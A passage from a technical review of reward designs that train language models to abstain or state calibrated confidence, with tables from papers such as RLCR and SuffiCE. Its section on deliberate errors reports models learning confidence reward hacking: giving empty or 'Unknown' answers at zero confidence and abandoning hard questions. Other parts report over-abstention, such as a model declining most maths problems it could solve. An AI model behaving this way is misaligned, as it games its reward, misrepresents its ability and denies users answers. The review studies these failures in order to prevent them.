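| "I don't know" | 0 | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if it also explains correctly what is missing |

Abstain-R1 doesn't penalise errors directly. On an answerable question, a wrong guess scores better than an abstention, so even a model with no idea of the answer should guess unless it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The reward therefore teaches a model to spot missing information, while TruthRL's reward teaches it to abstain when it would probably be wrong.

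The table compares each method with the untrained model and with similar training that gave no reason to abstain. For TruthRL, this comparison training used a reward that treated abstentions as errors, and for Abstain-R1 it left out unanswerable questions. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG and for the answerable questions in Liang and colleagues' own test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
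|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama, no reason to abstain | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, untrained | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, no reason to abstain | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

Both methods improve accuracy over the untrained model, as both papers emphasise. Compared with the middle rows, however, both lose some right answers by abstaining. TruthRL lost 3.7 points of right answers and avoided 20.1 points of errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is above about 0.2. Abstain-R1 lost 10.3 points and avoided 9.6, so on answerable questions alone it is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is larger than the reward for a right answer.

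Its benefit comes from the unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1 declined 68.1% of them, compared with 9.4% for the untrained model, 4.4% for the version trained without unanswerable questions, and 52.2% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. In 55.1% of cases, Abstain-R1 also explained correctly what was missing, which is more useful than just saying "I don't know". If answering an unanswerable question counts as an error with a penalty of 1, Abstain-R1 scores better overall once about 1% of questions are unanswerable.

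When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, the share of those questions the model declined rose from 20.4% to 36.2%, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. The model also declined more of the unanswerable questions (82.4%), so a test containing only those would have ranked this over-cautious version first.

Wei and colleagues tried changing TruthRL's abstention reward too.

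| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their score uses a penalty of 1, the penalty that corresponds to that reward. A reward of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 3, and it does best when the score uses that penalty. The abstention they call excessive is the right amount for someone with more to lose from errors.

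*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for using a 50% threshold however difficult the question is, and proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1 when all attempts at a question fail to −1 when all succeed. But a fixed threshold doesn't treat all questions as equally difficult, since a model will fall below it more often on hard ones. If the reward falls linearly, answering still has the higher expected reward above 50%, as in TruthRL, but the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining doubles, which may give training a clearer signal.

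A well-chosen reward can still fail if the grader is inaccurate. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on nearly every question, getting 3.6% wrong and practically none right. A rigid check can mark correct answers as wrong because of their wording, which can teach the model to abstain even when it knows the answer.

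### Transfer to new subjects

TruthRL's caution carried over well to other factual questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, then tested the Llama model on three other question sets, again with retrieved documents.

| Question set | Right, untrained → TruthRL | Wrong, untrained → TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.9% → 53.7% | 50.7% → 24.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.6% → 52.3% | 49.0% → 14.9% |
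| MuSiQue | 12.5% → 15.0% | 73.0% → 15.9% |

TruthRL's caution also reduced its right answers on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. The version with no reason to abstain got 26.1% of these questions right, and TruthRL got over two-fifths fewer right. But 73.7% of that version's replies were wrong, and TruthRL avoided most of those errors.

The training transferred less well to mathematics. On GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly, but the model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it can't answer. When trained on CRAG and tested on GSM8K, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The model had solved 83% before training, so it was now abstaining on many problems it had been able to solve.

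Abstain-R1 improved less on test sets that were not part of its training. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose by 59 percentage points on Liang and colleagues' own test, which draws on the same kinds of tasks as the training data, but by only 10 points on Abstain-QA and 9 on SelfAware, which were both new to the model. Accuracy on Abstain-QA hardly changed, and the share of answerable questions the model declined rose by 1.5 points.

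Mohamadi and colleagues tested their trained models only on the kind of puzzle they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the training transfers to other tasks. Prompting has an advantage here because it involves no training data. Zong and colleagues tested their prompt with five models on three question sets, including PopQA. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the full prompt was better than versions without the norms or the abstention payoff at getting models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong.

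In all of these training studies, the penalty was part of the reward but was not stated in the question, so each model learned only the level of caution suited to one penalty. A hospital and a quiz app would need different versions of the model, or one model that also outputs the probability that its answer is right and lets each of them choose a cut-off for answering.

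## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Errors harm some users more than others, so one model can suit them all only if the probabilities it states are accurate. To train for this accuracy, developers replace the fixed penalty for wrong answers with one that grows with the model's stated confidence.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues, who work at MIT, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the answer's correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

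reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Raising the stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.24 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.56 if it is wrong. This increases the expected reward only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

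The proof that honesty pays takes a few lines. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the squared error averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever the answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which makes the last term zero. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability. (Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so p means the chance of being right given what the model can work out.)

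Suppose a model gives one date a 60% chance and another a 30% chance. Choosing the likelier date and stating 60% earns 0.36 on average. Stating 90% for the same date earns 0.27, and choosing the other date and stating 30% earns 0.09.

Under RLCR, a model should always answer rather than abstain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected reward if the model states 5% confidence, while "I don't know" with zero confidence gets no reward. The user or a program then discards answers whose stated confidence is below the cut-off.

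The proof also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected reward in correctness-only training but only 0.03 with RLCR. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 with RLCR. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, which could slow learning on hard material.

### What RLCR achieved

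Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which hold the facts needed for the answer. Damani and colleagues cut this to eight paragraphs for their 20,000 training questions, keeping both key paragraphs in a third of the questions, one in another third, and neither in the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation that had caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment. The model had to reason, answer, analyse what could be wrong with the answer, and then state its confidence.

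The main test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present. Six other sets tested whether the training carried over to trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
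| Correctness-only, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, because it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. RLCR removed almost all of this miscalibration and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. On 500 held-out questions with key paragraphs missing, as in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.54 for correctness-only training.

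The fixed abstention reward improved calibration much less. A model trained that way only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so the training doesn't reward it for distinguishing 60% from 95%.

The average over the six other sets hides large differences.

| Question set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
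| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR did worse than correctness-only training on CommonsenseQA, where near-certainty about every answer is nearly right. If the RLCR model was too confident throughout SimpleQA and too cautious throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. That difference is in the right direction but much too small, because its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

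One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also answered incorrectly, naming a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it gave a confidence of 25% and added that he wasn't well known in the field. A model trained with RLCR can still give wrong names, and the low confidence it reports helps only if someone reads it or a program acts on it.

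The written analysis of what could be wrong accounts for only part of the gain in calibration. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When tokens are expensive, RLCR without the analysis looks like a good compromise.

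The model's stated confidences in different answers to the same question also became more coherent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences of the distinct ones, which should total at most 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar question sets they were too high, though closer to 1 than those of the model trained only for correctness. Stated confidences can also improve accuracy when the model answers a question many times, because weighting each answer's vote by its confidence picks the right answer more often than a plain majority vote.

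RLCR's results vary with the model and the subject. On HotpotQA, it lowered OLMo-2-7B's ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23. On mathematics, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at about the same accuracy. A second model trained to rate the mathematics answers did equally well and was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67).

Damani and colleagues matched that ranking by first having the model imitate 500 detailed analyses of its solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. An instruction in the prompt not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

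### Averaging over every threshold

RLCR's reward is an average of fixed-penalty rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after a simpler idea failed.

Wu and colleagues first tried to train one model for all thresholds by stating the threshold in the prompt. Each training question came with a random threshold t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t). On the 2024 AIME, the trained model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. The model also declined too many problems at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to the reward.

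They then had the model state a confidence and used a program to withhold any answer whose confidence was below a threshold t. The training reward was the average reward the model would earn across all thresholds.

One version of the score gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention, where t is the confidence threshold. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a model that states a confidence of 0.7 answers 70% of the time, when the threshold is below 0.7, and abstains the other 30%, when the threshold averages 0.85.

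- If the answer is right, it earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.955.
- If the answer is wrong, it earns 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255.

Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 0.91 and −0.49, and doesn't change which choice is best. RLCR gives the same rewards: 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and −0.7² = −0.49.

For any confidence q, the averages are q + (1 − q²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one. Doubling each average and subtracting 1 gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every penalty at once.

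The penalty for a confident error depends on how the scores are scaled. Averaging the original scores, with their penalties of t/(1 − t), gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An error at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points instead of 0.98, and the loss grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. A developer can also give some thresholds more weight than others. When Wu and colleagues put most of the weight near 0 and 1, calibration on the AIME got slightly worse, but filtering by confidence improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by more.

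Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. The table includes GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, which was only prompted for its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
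| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward (as in RLCR) | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, so this estimate requires no extra training. It was the best-calibrated signal here.

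Wu and colleagues stress how much a model gains from withholding answers below each threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, this multiplied the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5, so the small model was better at recognising its errors. But GPT-5 started from a much better ratio and was still more reliable after filtering, with about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the small model.

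The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training on mathematics lowered the small model's smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. Wu and colleagues describe this calibration as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451) and Grok 4 (0.307), but that comparison is too favourable, because the model was right 5.8% of the time and stated about 50% confidence on average. The critic's estimate transferred even less well, with a smoothed ECE of 0.665, so it suits applications close to the training problems.

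They also trained the model to give each step of a solution its own confidence, although the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. One version multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. This can leave every step overconfident, because ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong. Using the lowest step confidence instead encourages the model to single out the weakest step. This version separated right from wrong steps better, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.741 for multiplication.

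### When a deliberate error pays better

A model can maximise the calibration part of the reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this when they took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier term alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero.

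Rewarding correctness as well prevents deliberate errors only if that reward is large enough. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term to improve calibration. An honest attempt with probability p of being right then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 1/2, while a deliberate error at zero confidence always earns 0. The table also shows a reward that replaces the Brier term with a logarithmic one, adding ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

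| Chance of being right | Plain Brier (RLCR) | Doubled Brier | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If a model has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.09 under the plain reward but −0.12 under the doubled one, so a deliberate error earns more under the doubled reward. The doubled reward even discourages learning, because a model's expected reward falls when its chance of being correct improves from 10% to 30%.

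Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). It can arise without the model planning to cheat. If a few of its sampled replies are "Unknown" with zero confidence, and these receive more reward than its honest attempts to answer, the training algorithm makes them more common.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. For their version of HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two random sources from each question, which makes the question harder if one or both of the relevant sources are missing. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

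| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Plain Brier (RLCR) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Doubled Brier | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Logarithm | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Brier term alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The doubled reward halved accuracy on hard questions but cut it by only about a sixth on easy ones. This matches the theory, in which honest effort increases the expected reward only when the chance of a correct answer is above 50% with the doubled reward, or above about 65% with the logarithmic one.

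The theory doesn't predict how severe the hacking will be in a particular training run. On the ordinary HotpotQA questions, neither unsafe reward lowered accuracy by more than about a percentage point. On BigMath, a large set of mathematics problems, the doubled reward did no visible harm, but on the harder DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy from about 50% on the easy problems to zero. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA and found no hacking, only slightly lower accuracy (59.5% against 62.1%). In a toy task where the model guessed the next of five symbols from at most five earlier ones, the same reward made it give up almost every time.

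Tan and colleagues point out that hacking on only the hard questions is difficult to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training. Developers should therefore track accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. A calibration score won't reveal the problem, since deliberate errors at zero confidence improve the score.

This result may be acceptable to some, since a model that writes "Unknown" whenever its chance of being correct is below 50% behaves like one trained with an error penalty of 1. But a false name given with zero confidence gets the same reward as "Unknown", and a model that gives up on hard questions stops learning to solve them. A developer who wants abstentions should reward them explicitly.

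### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from hacking. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

- As q rises, f changes by (1 − q) for every q that g loses. In symbols, f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q.
- f never falls and g never rises as the confidence increases.
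- As the confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Under the first two, a model does best by stating the true probability, p. If it raises its stated confidence slightly above q, it gains in proportion to p(1 − q) and loses in proportion to (1 − p)q, and these balance when q = p.

The third condition rules out deliberate errors. An honest model earns pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p) on average. Given the first condition, the slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), so a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward as long as f is at least as large as g. The gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

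The plain Brier reward only just passes, because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. With the doubled term, f is 1 − 2 = −1 at zero confidence while g is 0, so the reward fails. To pass, the weight on the Brier term can't exceed the reward for a correct answer. With the logarithm, f has no lower limit, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. Correctness-only training passes trivially, because its reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

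Tan and colleagues also prove that every weighted average of fixed-penalty rewards is safe, and that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. A developer can therefore choose how much weight to give each threshold, and the resulting reward will be safe.

The logarithm is usable with two changes, a smaller weight and a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues divided it by ln 202, or about 5.3, so that right and wrong answers earn the same reward at a confidence of 1/203. Above that level, right answers earn more than wrong ones, and a program can raise any lower confidence to 1/203. Even without the minimum, the smaller weight kept accuracy on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions at 0.21.

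Safe rewards can still encourage caution or boldness. The Brier reward penalises overstating a probability as much as understating it by the same amount. The reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one penalises overstatement more, and models trained with it tended to be less overconfident. That may suit a medical tool, but plain Brier seems the sensible default because the other reward can lower accuracy. On the easy DeepMath-103K problems, accuracy was 33% with that reward and 51% with plain Brier.

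### Training the confidence without changing the answer

Another way to prevent hacking is to keep the answer out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its answer first and treats that answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward is used to train only this statement. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the confidence rescaled to a probability and kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite. Because the reward isn't applied to the answer, training doesn't encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

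On TriviaQA, this training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe of the model's internal state had a slightly lower ECE (0.019), but it ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.817) and transferred worse. On medical exam questions, training on trivia lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE hardly changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

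The method suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's answers and wants better confidences without the risk of making the answers worse. It can't improve the answers. It took seven days on one GPU, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested it only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If the model still needs to learn the task, training answers and confidences together may work better. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for accuracy. On HotpotQA, that model had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR, which trains both together.

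*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids reinforcement learning. It reads the probability that the model gives to each confidence from 0 to 100, instead of sampling one, and averages the squared error of each confidence, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives "20" and "80" a 50% chance each and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. Ordinary gradient training can reduce this loss directly by moving probability from "80" to "20". Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

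ConfTuner needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training takes four minutes on four GPUs. The results depend heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because ConfTuner needs so little data and training time, it is worth trying first. A developer whose model improves as little as Qwen2.5-7B did can then move on to reinforcement learning.

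This training can also help when a model is available only through its maker's service, because a second model can be trained to rate its answers. A Llama model trained this way to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097 over five question sets, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Its ratings were only slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.595, so they would be a weak guide to which answers to check.

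### Confidence in the reasoning

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in it all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- For a right answer, the penalty is a weight times (q − r)², so the two confidences should agree.
- For a wrong answer, it is a weight times r², so the model loses more if it trusted the reasoning that led there.

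The table compares this with RLCR and correctness-only training on mathematics, the subject of the training, and on six sets of other questions.

| Model and training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Other questions: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
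| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), correctness-only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

On the Llama model, RLCR reduced accuracy on mathematics by more than 7 points. The claim that RLCR calibrates a model without reducing its accuracy therefore holds for the ideal policy but not for every training run. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

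RL-ARC's gains in calibration may come from lowering stated confidence rather than from better attention to reasoning. With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both weights are 1 and a model has a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. RL-ARC therefore pushes stated confidence below the true probability. Because models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, this would lower ECE there even if r contained no information about the reasoning. A uniform push towards caution wouldn't change AUROC, which did not improve on unfamiliar questions for either model in the table (0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for the Llama model with both methods). It did rise for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

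RL-ARC suits a reasoning model that will be asked unfamiliar questions and whose developer prefers too little confidence to too much. Plain RLCR is better for someone who needs the stated number to be a true probability, for example to compare it with a threshold based on how harmful an error would be.

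## Training confidence to follow the evidence

RLCR's training questions often lacked a key paragraph, but each question appeared with only one set of paragraphs, so the reward was never based on comparing the same question with and without a piece of evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li and colleagues train on that comparison. Their method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), teaches a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to answer correctly from the evidence it has.

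### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence ignores a key document, as in the earlier example where it always stated 60%. It can do this by stating a question's average success rate for every version of that question. If it answers correctly 10% of the time without the document and 90% of the time with it, and the two versions are equally common, it would state 50% confidence in both.

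Li and colleagues propose a stricter standard, evidence-state calibration. It requires a model's confidence to match its chance of answering correctly, and to change by the same amount when new evidence changes that chance.

They prove that a model's error has two parts. Take a question with m evidence states, and let c be the confidence in a state and p the chance of a correct answer there. Then

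average of (c − p)² = (average c − average p)² + (sum of δ²)/(2m²)

For two states, δ is the change in confidence minus the change in p. The sum covers every pair of states in both directions. The first part of the error is zero if the confidence is right on average for the question, and the second is zero if confidence always changes by as much as the chance of success.

In the example, the document raises the chance of success by 0.8 but leaves confidence unchanged, so δ² is 0.64 in each direction. The second part is (0.64 + 0.64)/8 = 0.16. The table compares this with the values for other confidences in the same two states.

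| Confidence without and with the document | Error in the average | Error in the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

No constant confidence can reduce the second part below 0.16, the variance of the two success rates. The proof uses the fact that variance equals half the average squared difference between pairs of values. Applying this to the errors c − p, which differ by δ between two states, gives the second part.

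The ordinary Brier score penalises a model for stating the same confidence whatever the evidence. If a model's answer has a 10% chance of being right on one version of a question and a 90% chance on another, stating 0.5 both times scores 0.25 on average, while stating 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.09. But this difference shows up only if the test contains several versions of each question, and a model can also lower its Brier score just by learning which questions are hard.

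### How SuffiCE works

Li and colleagues first built the evidence states from three sources: real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases (MIMIC), cases from the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), and questions that need facts from three paragraphs (MuSiQue). They divided each patient's record into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, and combined the history with different subsets of the rest. For MuSiQue, they included none, one, two or all three of the supporting paragraphs. This produced 1,200 states from 200 admissions, 1,030 from 209 exam cases and 2,100 from 280 questions.

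Next, the model answers ten times from each state, and the share of correct answers becomes the target. If three of the ten are right, the target is 0.3.

A copy of the model then reads the same question and evidence, with a prompt asking whether the information is enough to answer correctly. The prompt offers two replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". SuffiCE doesn't wait for a reply, but reads the probabilities of the two letters and computes

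confidence = P(A)/(P(A) + P(S))

If A has a probability of 0.6 and S has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

Finally, training adjusts the copy to bring this confidence closer to the target. With a target of p̂, the loss is −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c), which is the logarithmic score averaged over the ten answers. For a target of 0.3, the loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.3 and 0.95 at 0.7. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most half the excess loss. At a confidence of 0.7, that limit is 0.17 and the squared error is 0.16. Lowering the loss therefore limits both parts of the error.

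The original model supplies the answers and training changes only the copy, so confidence reward hacking can't arise.

The share correct among ten answers is a rough target. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.5, the share will typically be off by about 0.16. But the errors go in both directions and average out over many states. Li and colleagues estimate that these errors account for less than a thirteenth of SuffiCE's remaining Brier score.

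### How much the training helped

Li and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from a different developer. Each learned to predict its own success rates. Each cell gives the Brier scores for the untrained A-or-S signal, the same signal after Platt scaling, and SuffiCE. Platt scaling is a simple rescaling that fits two numbers to the training data and keeps the order of the states. The Brier scores here compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were right, so they tend to be lower than scores based on single answers.

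| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 → 0.097 → 0.085 | 0.132 → 0.108 → 0.103 | 0.122 → 0.097 → 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 → 0.110 → 0.098 | 0.268 → 0.134 → 0.107 | 0.197 → 0.099 → 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 → 0.099 → 0.080 | 0.143 → 0.126 → 0.091 | 0.182 → 0.123 → 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 → 0.124 → 0.105 | 0.223 → 0.150 → 0.141 | 0.184 → 0.142 → 0.134 |

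SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained signal, but by only 5–28% compared with rescaling. In 11 of the 12 combinations, rescaling alone achieved more than half of the improvement. A developer who only needs a better average level of confidence can get most of the benefit from rescaling, with much less work.

Rescaling can't move one state's confidence above another's, and training helps more with this ordering. Li and colleagues took every pair of states of the same question in which one had more evidence, and correlated the change in confidence with the change in success. On MuSiQue, this correlation was 0.39 to 0.43 with rescaling and 0.61 to 0.72 with SuffiCE. The gains on MedQA were smaller, and for Kimi K2.6 the rise from 0.44 to 0.47 was less than the typical difference between training runs.

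Better confidence estimates don't improve the answers themselves. On MuSiQue, the 10% of states with the highest SuffiCE confidence led to correct answers 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the top 10% by the untrained signal. At 69% accuracy, answers would gain points on average with an error penalty of 1, but lose about 0.24 points each with a penalty of 3.

To check that the varied evidence mattered, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on complete evidence only, for the same number of steps.

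| Test | Brier, complete evidence only | Brier, SuffiCE | Change correlation, complete evidence only | Change correlation, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| MedQA | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MuSiQue | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

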